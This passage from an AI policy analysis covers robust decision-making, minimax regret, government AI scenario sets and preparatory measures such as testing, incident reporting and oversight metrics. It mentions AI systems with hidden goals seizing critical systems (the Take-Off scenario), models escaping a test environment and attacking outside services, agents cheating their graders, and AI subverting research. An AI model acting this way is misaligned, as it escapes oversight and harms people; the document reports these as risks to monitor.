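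Combining the forecasts into one best guess can make planning worse. The midpoint between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 is about 2038. A plan for that year would be eleven years late if the first forecast is right and twelve years early if the second is.

No one can reliably pick the best forecaster in advance, either. Lempert and colleagues describe how the American Press Association asked 74 noted commentators in 1893 what life would be like in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate electrically, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Some of the commentators forecast well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would.

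### Robust decision-making

Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, developed a method for such problems called robust decision-making. Analysts start with possible plans and look for the futures in which each one fails, rather than predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it. A robust plan performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, and by the standards of people with different values.

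The analysts begin by listing the actions a government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, how the two combine to produce results, and the measures people would use to judge those results. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of futures and calculates how each plan does in each one. The analysts pick a promising plan, and the computer searches for futures where the plan does badly. They revise the plan and repeat the search.

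The RAND team tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy was robust, since "Stay the Course", "Slight Speed-Up" and "Crash Effort" each did badly in some futures. Setting an environmental target and adjusting efforts to meet it worked better, but this strategy too had a bad worst case, so the team settled on a version with a "safety valve". Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe such a valve for climate policy as a way to ensure that emissions fall without excessive cost.

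Robust plans are often adaptive, like this one, meaning they specify in advance how to respond to new information. But Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. A plan to "monitor developments" is adaptive only if it specifies which developments would change what the government does.

Researchers could generate many trajectories for AI capabilities by taking economists' existing growth models and varying how quickly ideas get harder to find and how well labour can replace compute. Modelling the effects on society would be much harder. A computer search covers only the futures its model can produce, so the results could give false confidence if the model left out something important.

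### Measuring regret

Comparing plans across futures requires a score. Lempert and colleagues use regret, which they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. It is the gap between how well a plan performs in a given future and how well the best available plan would have performed there:

Regret of plan j in future f = best performance of any plan in f − performance of j in f

Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government can prepare only for fast progress, only for gradual progress, or adopt a staged plan, with inexpensive preparations now and stronger measures ready for later. Each invented figure below combines the plan's cost with the damage it fails to prevent, so lower is better.

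| Plan | Cost if fast | Cost if gradual | Regret if fast | Regret if gradual | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for fast | 10 | 40 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Only for gradual | 100 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Staged | 25 | 12 | 15 | 7 | 15 |

The staged plan costs 15 more than the cheapest plan if progress is fast and 7 more if progress is gradual. But its largest regret is 15, compared with 35 and 90 for the other plans, so it is the best choice under the minimax regret rule.

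A government willing to use probabilities can compare the plans by expected cost instead. If p is the chance of fast progress, the expected cost is 40 − 30p for the fast-only plan, 5 + 95p for the gradual-only plan and 12 + 13p for the staged plan. The staged plan has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 9% and 65%. The gradual-only plan is better below that range, and the fast-only plan is better above it.

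People who disagree about how likely fast progress is can therefore agree on a plan. With these costs, the staged plan is best whether someone puts the chance of fast progress at 14% or 49%. New evidence often wouldn't change the choice either. Someone who started at 20% and then saw evidence five times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress should move to about 56%, where the staged plan is still best. But someone who is sure that the chance is 3% or 80% should reject it.

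### The history of the rule, and its faults

Abraham Wald brought minimax reasoning into statistics. In the 1940s he treated a decision under uncertainty as a game against nature, and his rule was to choose the option whose worst possible loss was smallest. Savage thought this too pessimistic if "loss" included losses that no decision could have avoided.

Suppose fast progress in AI research also did 1,000 units of damage that no plan could prevent. The worst-case costs would become 1,010 for the fast-only plan, 1,100 for the gradual-only plan and 1,025 for the staged plan. Judged by worst-case cost, the best choice would change from the staged plan to the fast-only plan, though nothing the government could influence had changed. Regret excludes the unavoidable 1,000, so the staged plan would still be the best choice by that measure.

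Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's work, defended minimax regret as a compromise for groups whose members hold different beliefs. In the example, someone certain of fast progress thinks the staged plan is worse than their preferred plan by 15, and someone certain of gradual progress thinks it is worse by 7. Nobody, whatever probabilities they assign, thinks the difference is more than 15. This makes the rule attractive to a government that has to satisfy both camps.

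Savage later lost faith in minimax rules. In the preface to the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of an older school of statistics. By then he thought that rational people should act on their own probabilities, even when they can't base them on frequencies.

One fault of the rule is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan comes out best. Suppose the example also included a crash programme with a net gain of 20 if progress is fast and a net loss of 200 if it is gradual. Its largest regret would be 195, too high for it to be chosen. But it would be the best plan if progress is fast, so the other plans' regret in that case would be measured against its gain of 20. The staged plan's largest regret would rise from 15 to 45, and the fast-only plan would be chosen instead, with a largest regret of 35.

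Lempert and colleagues also note that the rule can overreact to improbable disasters, that it gives a view held by one person as much weight as a view held by thousands, and that participants can manipulate it by misstating their beliefs. They therefore use regret to search for a plan's weaknesses, and leave the final choice to people who have seen the results. That seems the right way to use regret in AI policy too.

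### The objection that scenarios need probabilities

A detailed story can feel more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. A minister who reads one vivid account of an intelligence explosion and one of gradual progress may also assume the two are equally likely because there are two of them.

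This is a good reason to discuss probabilities, though people don't have to agree on one. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the conclusion changes only for someone who believes the chance of fast progress is below 9% or above 65%. Officials can argue more usefully about whether the chance is outside that range than about whether it is 25% or 30%. Probabilities also become more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain.

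### The objection that several plans spread effort too thinly

A government has limited staff and money, and dividing them between plans for fast and slow progress may leave it poorly prepared for either. Some preparations need a minimum size to work. For example, a monitoring team achieves very little if it is too small to analyse what companies send it.

The example also shows how inefficient a staged plan can be and still be worth choosing. If it cost 40 in the fast case and 25 in the gradual one, its largest regret would be 30, still just below the fast-only plan's 35, but it would have the lowest expected cost only if the chance of fast progress were between 25% and about 33%. If it cost 50 and 30, it would have neither the smallest maximum regret nor, at any probability, the lowest expected cost. The argument for planning for several trajectories therefore doesn't justify every compromise,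 and a poorly funded staged plan can be worse than committing to one future.

Many preparations are useful however fast AI research progresses, so planning for several trajectories doesn't really divide the effort. Toner and colleagues give the example of better defences against cyberattacks. Hospitals and power companies need these to protect against attacks that use existing AI models.

### The objection that the fast case should come first

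Some people accept that fast progress is unlikely but argue that governments should concentrate on it because the stakes are so high. Higher stakes do weaken the case for the gradual-only plan. If the loss from being unprepared for fast progress were 1,000 instead of 100, that plan would have the lowest expected loss only when the chance of fast progress was below about 0.7%.

Whether governments should then choose the fast-only plan depends on how well the staged plan would work if progress is fast. If the staged plan's cost in that case stays at 25, it remains the best choice up to a 65% chance of fast progress. If all three costs in the fast case rise tenfold, to 100, 1,000 and 250, the staged plan has the lowest expected cost only when the chance of fast progress is between about 1% and 16%, and the fast-only plan has the lowest maximum regret.

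The objection is therefore right about measures that could prevent irreversible harm but must be in place beforehand. A staged plan that waited for a warning before introducing them would fail in the future where they mattered most. The objection is much weaker for measures that a government can introduce quickly, or whose delay causes repairable damage. The same reasoning can also go too far, because if the imagined stakes are large enough, even an extremely improbable future will dominate every decision.

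### The objection that preparation invites harmful policy

Preparing for an emergency can make officials more inclined to declare one. A government that expects explosive AI progress might restrict useful AI, protect the largest companies from competition or create powers that a later government abuses. Even modest rules can backfire. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws could give company lawyers more say over what officials learn, and workshop participants with government experience said companies had been quite willing to share information informally.

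IFP replies that failing to prepare could produce worse policy, because the public will demand action if serious harm occurs, and politicians without a considered plan may adopt a crude one. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using AI to solve other problems. This prediction about politics is plausible, but IFP offers little evidence on how often preparation prevents an overreaction.

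IFP's criteria for choosing measures are a more practical answer. It recommends measures that:

- focus on serious and irreversible harms;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- bring some benefit even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
- don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- don't create regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse.

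A government could apply these criteria without deciding which camp is right. The criteria would rule out much of what critics fear, though people would still disagree about which powers could be misused.

### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

There is little good evidence that thinking through scenarios leads to better decisions. The best-known success is the Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa, which described four futures for the country after apartheid, called "Ostrich", "Lame Duck", "Icarus" and "Flamingos". In "Icarus", a majority government came to power quickly on promises it couldn't keep. Lempert and colleagues note that people credit the scenarios with giving South Africans a shared language for debating the end of apartheid. Even people who had never read the scenarios could use the names. But we can't know what South Africa would have done without the scenarios.

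Lempert and colleagues admire scenario planning but describe two weaknesses. A handful of scenarios will miss many important futures, and the choice of which to include is somewhat arbitrary. People also prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories of slow change. For AI, this could lead planners to focus on an intelligence explosion and neglect gradual trajectories, such as a steady loss of entry-level jobs.

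The other weakness is that many exercises are disconnected from actual decisions, so officials spend a day discussing the future and then return to the same budgets and plans. Robust decision-making is meant partly to fix this by comparing specific policies. RAND researchers have used parts of the method in military procurement, higher education and environmental policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that the wider family of methods could repair conversations between experts, officials and the public. Wide use shows that organisations find such methods helpful, but better results would be stronger evidence that they work.

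A related RAND method, assumption-based planning, starts from an organisation's existing plan. Staff identify the assumptions it depends on, then decide how to protect the organisation if each one fails and what would warn them that it was failing. The US Army has used this method to make its long-term plans less vulnerable. An AI ministry could apply it to a budget that assumes companies will always release their best models within a few months.

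## The scenarios governments and institutes have written

Officials can test a plan against several scenarios that others have already written. In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science published five in *AI Scenarios 2030* for all departments to share. An international organisation and a European think tank have each published a set. All three sets allow for both slow and fast progress, but they cover different questions, and events in 2026 have already made some of their assumptions out of date.

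### How the UK built its scenarios

The UK exercise began in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They looked for factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can predict with confidence. The current version has six of these "critical uncertainties":

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and whether shortages of compute, data or better algorithms hold it back.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries can build leading models, and who can afford to use them.
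- **Security:** whether people can control AI and prevent its misuse.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do unsupervised.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly replaces workers or mainly helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on common standards or compete.

The original exercise had five uncertainties, because it treated job losses as part of adoption. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded implausible or contradictory combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

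Planners call this method general morphological analysis. It makes a team consider futures it wouldn't otherwise have thought of, and give a reason for each one it drops. For example, the Government Office for Science thinks large job losses would require widespread adoption, so a team would have an obvious reason to discard a world in which AI replaces many workers but few firms use it.

The 2026 team kept the framework and most of the themes but rewrote every scenario and replaced one. It also scored each of the six uncertainties from 1 to 5. This allows 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios are only a tiny sample.

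The scenarios have no probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope, and argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved with more data or calculation. That claim is too strong, since METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their estimates within days. A department that wants rough odds can use the ones economists gave the Forecasting Research Institute for slow, moderate and rapid progress, though the institute's definitions differ somewhat from the UK's.

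The scenarios also deliberately leave out anything the UK government might do in response, because a scenario that already included a successful retraining programme would be useless for testing one. This makes them bleaker than the future is likely to be, since ministers would be unlikely to let unemployment reach recession levels without acting.

### Five futures on three trajectories

Scores in the table range from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). A high displacement score means that AI mostly replaces workers. Even a capability score of 1 means that AI is substantially better than in June 2026.

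| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

On the slowest of the three capability trajectories, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as chips and specialised data run short and today's model designs reach their limits. Firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, progress slows because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, so AI spreads further, but attackers generally outpace defenders. In both scenarios,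 AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

On the middle trajectory, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of a remote worker's job. Augmented Growth is the most hopeful scenario. People stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, the economy booms and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two US companies dominate the market, British firms replace large numbers of staff, and much of the profit goes abroad. In both scenarios, AI does a large share of AI research, but returns diminish because compute and good data are scarce. People who think the need to run experiments tightly limits progress expect something similar.

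Take-Off is the only scenario on the fast trajectory. In it, automated AI research sets off rapid recursive self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The US government and leading US companies control the best systems, with China close behind, and both sides neglect safety as they race. By 2030, the leading system controls critical systems and has hidden goals that it acquired during training.

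Scenarios on the same trajectory can have different outcomes. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. A slow trajectory can also speed up. The Government Office for Science warns that a breakthrough after a slowdown could take institutions by surprise, and that in Transformation Economy the full automation of AI research could still produce a sudden jump after 2030.

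The scenarios are weakest on fast progress. Take-Off combines rapid progress with misaligned AI, an arms race, quick adoption and mass unemployment, so officials whose plan fails in it can't easily tell which of these caused the failure. No scenario combines fast progress in AI research with slow adoption, the combination that best fits the evidence of late 2026. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that capability could be high and adoption low if laws, habits and organisations were slow to change. A department can test that case by keeping Take-Off's capability score at 5 and cutting its adoption score to 1.

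### An employment scheme in five futures

The Government Office for Science recommends three ways to use the scenarios. In backcasting, officials describe the 2030 they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also add a shock, such as a safety check that turns out not to work, and see how it changes each scenario. In a stress test, they check one policy against all five scenarios to find where it fails.

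Suppose a government offers anyone who loses a job because of AI six months of living costs and a college course to prepare for a different office job. Claimants apply online, and income tax funds the scheme. The scheme is invented, but the labour markets below come from the UK scenarios.

In Slow Burn, the scheme is probably large enough. Job losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as customer service and accountancy, and many firms simply hire fewer people. But a graduate who never gets a first job can't claim, because claimants must have lost a job. Many who do claim end up in much lower-paid work, since few new kinds of job appear.

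In Open Frontier, layoffs are bigger and include some middle managers in finance, technology and professional services. Most of these people find work again at lower pay, so topping up their wages might help them more than a training course would. Hostile states also often use AI to attack critical infrastructure in this scenario, and because the scheme is online-only, it might be unable to pay anyone for weeks.

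In the Augmented Growth scenario, overall unemployment is stable, so few people would claim training offered only to those without jobs. Officials might conclude that the policy had worked. But many workers now direct teams of AI agents and can no longer do their work when the AI fails. They need training but don't qualify because they still have jobs.

The scheme fails in the Transformation Economy scenario. From 2029 firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Retraining for another office job is a poor choice when AI can do that job too, and the remaining openings mostly need physical skill or human contact. Income tax receipts fall just as claims rise. If claims rose tenfold within a year, colleges expanding by a quarter each year would need more than ten years to catch up.

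Unemployment is even higher in Take-Off, but the economy grows rapidly, so the country can afford to support people. However, more of its income goes to owners of capital and less to workers, so a support scheme that relies on income tax could run short of money even though the country is rich. Using AI to decide who qualifies is also risky, because officials in this scenario approve recommendations they barely understand, from systems whose goals may differ from theirs.

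If AI capability advanced as in the Take-Off scenario but adoption followed Slow Burn, unemployment would look normal while AI research progressed rapidly inside a few companies. A scheme that expanded only when unemployment rose would therefore expand late.

Some changes would help in several of these futures. Letting new graduates claim would help in Slow Burn, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and wage top-ups in every scenario except Augmented Growth. Funding that doesn't depend on wages matters mainly in the last two scenarios, so the government could design it now and leave it unused. The department would also need to know which future was arriving. The UK guidance tells officials to decide for themselves what to measure.

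A stress test like this finds faults in a plan but doesn't show whether fixing them is worth the cost. The scenarios put unemployment at recession levels but give no percentage, so the department would have to supply its own figures before it could set a budget.

### The OECD's four rates of progress

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published scenarios that concentrate on the technology. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of them. The nine computer scientists and roboticists they interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, but had little confidence in their predictions.

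The paper scores AI separately on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and handling objects, rather than giving it one overall score. A score of 5 means human-level ability. In late 2024 the best AI scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress accelerates, the best AI reaches 5 by 2030 on everything except handling objects and controlling a robot, where it reaches 4.

Separate scores can describe AI that is strong in some ways and weak in others. Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each scenario. "Forgetful AI" can plan and create but hardly learns after its training, while "Digital-Only AI" does advanced office work but can't cope with physical surroundings. Digital-Only AI would change the employment example, because retraining office workers as electricians or carers would be much safer if robots remained bad at physical work. The paper doesn't describe labour markets, so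 a department would still need the UK scenarios or its own analysis for the rest of the test.

Hobbs and colleagues also calculate what each scenario could mean for software engineering. They start from GPT-5's 2025 time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and apply a different rule for each scenario. Their figures use 24-hour days, because they count a month as 43,830 minutes, so the last column converts them into eight-hour working days.

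| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Published figure for mid-2030 | In working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | Half a day |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 6 |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | 72 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over 91 |

Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but they call this figure "relatively arbitrary" and show that the date of the fastest scenario depends heavily on it. If the figure were 30%, AI would reach the "Accelerates" scenario in 2027. With 3% it would do so in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

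The 2027 date comes from assuming that the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 70% as long, so that infinitely many doublings fit into about 23 months. The date is therefore weak evidence of when such AI will arrive. The calculation is more useful for showing that a small disagreement about acceleration can shift the forecast date by ten years.

### A grid of speed and control

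*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

"Plateau", one of the gradual scenarios, has two endings, and a government that prepared only for the milder one would wrongly treat slow progress as safe. In both, high-quality data runs short, AI agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. In the milder ending, a huge training run brings only modest gains, share prices fall, and people get used to cheap and helpful AI. In the other, the training run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Users strip out its safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated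 hacking follows.

The grid comes from a larger exercise of the same kind as the UK's, in which the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most important for decisions and most independent of each other. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations, then cut these to about ten types of future. One of the nine questions is whether AI can speed up the whole of AI R&D at least threefold.

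A yes-or-no threshold can hide differences that governments would want to know about. If it refers to overall progress, the answer is "no" both for the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI at Anthropic and for a world in which AI doesn't help at all.

The Centre for Future Generations is unusually open about which futures it discarded and why. It dropped those in which powerful models can be downloaded but aren't misused on a large scale. It admitted that these weren't unlikely, but considered futures with such misuse more relevant to policy. It also dropped an AI arms race without automated research, which it considered unrealistic. The UK's Open Frontier scenario is close to that arms race, with the world split between US and Chinese spheres of influence even though AI never fully automates research. Two careful teams using similar methods disagreed about which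 futures were worth describing, which is a good reason to use more than one set of scenarios.

The scenario sets also treat jobs differently. The think tank classed job losses as a consequence of how independently AI can work, so it didn't vary them separately. The UK team made them a separate uncertainty, so its scenarios are much more useful for testing employment policy.

### How the sets look after the autumn of 2026

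The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues was already out of date when it came out in February 2026. It uses evidence up to October 2025, and its fastest projection gives a time horizon of less than five hours for February. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was more than twice as long, and even the low end of its confidence interval was above the projection. The paper extended the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, although the recent pace was already faster.

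By November, METR put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, close to the paper's figure for 2030 if progress slows. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the paper describes. The "Stalls" scenario therefore needs updating so that AI stays as capable as it was in late 2026.

"Plateau" has the same problem, since it describes progress levelling off by late 2026. The Centre for Future Generations finished writing the scenario in April 2025, before most of the recent acceleration. Its endings are still useful if planners move the slowdown to a later year.

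The UK set is newer, but it is inconsistent about the speed of progress. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures for the length of tasks AI can complete, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months, but its evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach tasks of one working month in spring 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one. On the middle trajectory, where progress merely continues, AI is doing tasks of a month or longer in 2030.

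The middle trajectory therefore looks cautious by this measure. However, the Government Office for Science warns that METR's data don't cover messier work and that it didn't extrapolate its scenarios from any single benchmark.

The date in Take-Off, the UK's fastest scenario, matters more. AI first outperforms top experts in 2029 in that scenario, but the AI Futures Project now thinks it about as likely as not that AI will match them before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would still call 2029 very early, so the UK team wasn't complacent. But the UK's scenarios are meant to stretch officials' thinking, so they should include the earlier dates that informed forecasters now take seriously.

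The problem is easy to fix. Departments should run Take-Off with both start dates, 2027 and 2029. Most of a stress test depends on what happens rather than when, so the employment scheme fails in the same ways with either date, but the earlier one leaves less time to repair it. If new funding and computer systems take two years to set up, a government that starts in January 2027 would be ready at the beginning of 2029, just in time for the published scenario but more than a year late if the same events begin in late 2027.

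In Slow Burn, one of the UK's slower scenarios for 2030, AI accelerates AI research but doesn't fully automate it. That already fairly describes Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. For the scenario to come true, the most important research decisions would have to remain unautomated for about another three years, even as models continued to improve until 2028. That is possible, particularly if research judgement proves much harder to train than coding.

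### Whether the scenarios have changed any decisions

There is better evidence that governments use these scenarios than that the scenarios change their decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier set widely and still ask for it often. Thirteen departments and other government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the new set. According to a summary published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That made them part of the advice governments receive, but it doesn't show what any government did with that advice.

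The most detailed example comes from the UK's Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff adapted the scenarios to examine the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, then used the answers to refine the scenarios. They wanted to find where current strategies could fail and which actions would work in several futures. The case study describes the method but doesn't name a strategy that the department changed.

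The department also left out both slow scenarios. It assumed that AI would become highly capable and tested only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it thought the important question for health care was how the UK would use such AI. Its tests therefore miss futures in which a hospital has cut staff or cancelled a building because it expected savings from AI that never came. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps some AI out of health care. A budget that depended on savings from AI would pass all three of the department's tests but fail in a future that the government's own scenario team considers plausible.

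## Measures to take now and measures to hold ready

A government can sort its options by when it would need them, even if it can't tell how fast AI research will speed up. Some measures, such as better defences against hacking, are worth taking at any speed. Others help show whether progress is fast or slow. The strongest, such as limits on how companies use their chips, make sense only if progress becomes dangerously fast. A government can prepare those now and use them only after an observation agreed in advance, called a trigger.

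Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly recommend in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. IFP makes 23 recommendations to US policymakers and describes all of them as preparatory.

### Measures that help at any speed

Governments need staff who can judge what companies say about their own models. In the US, most of them would work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. It also wants CAISI to place some of its staff inside the leading companies. If progress is gradual, the same experts can advise other agencies on hacking, biological risks and finance.

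A strict testing rule may achieve little without enough staff, especially during fast progress, when testing matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must test leading models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the tests missed their deadline. If CAISI could finish one test a month and faster progress brought four new models a month, three of them could reach the public without a complete test.

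Cyber defence is urgent because restricting a dangerous model gives defenders little time. IFP estimates that Chinese models and freely downloadable ones are about eight months behind the leading US models, and that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. It proposes a three-year national effort, "Operation Patchlight", to give AI tools and free compute to defenders of critical infrastructure so they can find and fix flaws in open-source code. In another project, AI would translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors. Both would be useful even if AI stopped improving, since Claude Mythos Preview has already found flaws faster than people can patch them.

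Biological defences need an even earlier start. IFP argues that AI can supply the knowledge that attackers mostly lack, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment, which take years to build. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators, and spending $80 million a year on a system to detect new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and clinics. The threat is uncertain. As of mid-2025, studies had found no significant benefit to novices from AI, though models have kept improving on biology tests. But respirators and wastewater monitoring would help in a natural pandemic even if the threat from AI turned out to be small.

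Incident reporting lets officials learn from failures before worse ones happen. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use was involved. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside services.

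The bill's weak point is the word "critical". The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. A list of specific events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, would be easier to enforce.

Employees may also know about dangers that no report mentions. Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but risky uses of automated research are often legal. California's law has begun to close this gap, and a bill in Congress would strengthen protection nationally.

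### Indicators that lead and indicators that lag

A leading indicator changes before automation speeds up research, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Tests of what AI can do may be a leading indicator, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can rely on it. Data from inside companies tend to lag, but they show how people use AI in practice.

Toner and colleagues list indicators of both kinds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, proposes 14 metrics, some of which overlap with that list. The table combines the most useful entries from both.

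| Indicator | Leads or lags | Who has the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on long or messy tasks | May lead | Companies and outside testers | Messy tasks are hard to define and score |
| Tests of AI research skills | May lead | Companies and outside testers | Tests differ from real work |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | May lag | Mostly companies | Companies may consider it sensitive |
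| Gap between internal and public models | May lag | Companies | Secrecy about unreleased models |
| Division of compute between activities | May lag | Companies, though outsiders can estimate it | Someone has to classify each use |
| Number of human researchers | May lag | Companies, though outsiders can estimate it | Companies may sideline staff before dismissing them |

Toner and colleagues consider three indicators especially valuable and easy to collect now: success on long tasks, measurements of research progress such as the compute figure, and researchers' own impressions. But researchers' impressions are hard to interpret, as Anthropic's staff polls have shown.

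Chan and colleagues also want to measure oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, since AI agents leave detailed records and could free people to check them. But automation could also widen the gap. Suppose a team used to write and review 100 code changes a day, and with AI it produces 800 and reviews 200. It now reviews twice as many changes, but the share it reviews has fallen from 100% to 25%.

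Several of the 14 metrics would reveal such a change. One is the share of AI-produced work found to have defects, and another is how much companies use AI in important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if both rose together. These metrics could justify government action even without agreement on how fast AI was improving.

### Disclosure without trade secrets

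Companies have most of the data that governments need, and some of it could help their competitors. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give the government detailed, sensitive information and give the public a more general report. CAISI already has voluntary partnerships through which companies can share information privately. If those failed, the US government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to require private disclosure.

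Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals or averages. They recommend starting with four metrics: the use of AI in important decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, how companies divide their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Averages protect secrets but can hide a sharp acceleration at one company, which officials most need to see. If five companies moved at the same pace and one then doubled its pace, the average would rise by only 20%. Officials would therefore need figures for each company, even if the public saw only the average.

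IFP wants companies to publish more of this information voluntarily. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and documents describing how a model should behave. IFP argues that the leading US and Chinese companies probably know the general technical trends already, so publishing them would reveal little. This argument is convincing for a figure such as the division of compute, but less so for details of a new training method. Voluntary disclosure has also produced the patchy record that IFP wants to improve.

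Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, make a more specific proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it and how long it took. AI and human reviewers would then classify each job by whether it helped make models more capable. The company would publish the resulting percentages, and an independent auditor would check them.

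Larsen and Dean's imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. A competitor reading those figures would learn the company's priorities but not its methods. Work that serves two purposes, such as a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful, is hard to classify. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, but they admit that many cases are borderline.

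### Proposals for pacing AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found the term vague and proposed an "if-then" version. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making further automation safer, or helping society withstand the effects.

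IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for pacing in advance, though it does not argue that the risks justify pacing now. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, and how companies could move resources and stay in business. Even paced research might improve AI much faster than today's research does. The aim would be to prevent daily jumps as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

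Measures that take effect only if a company crosses a threshold could help people with different forecasts agree, since those who expect gradual progress also expect that no company will cross it. But people are most likely to disagree about the thresholds, which IFP leaves for CAISI to set.

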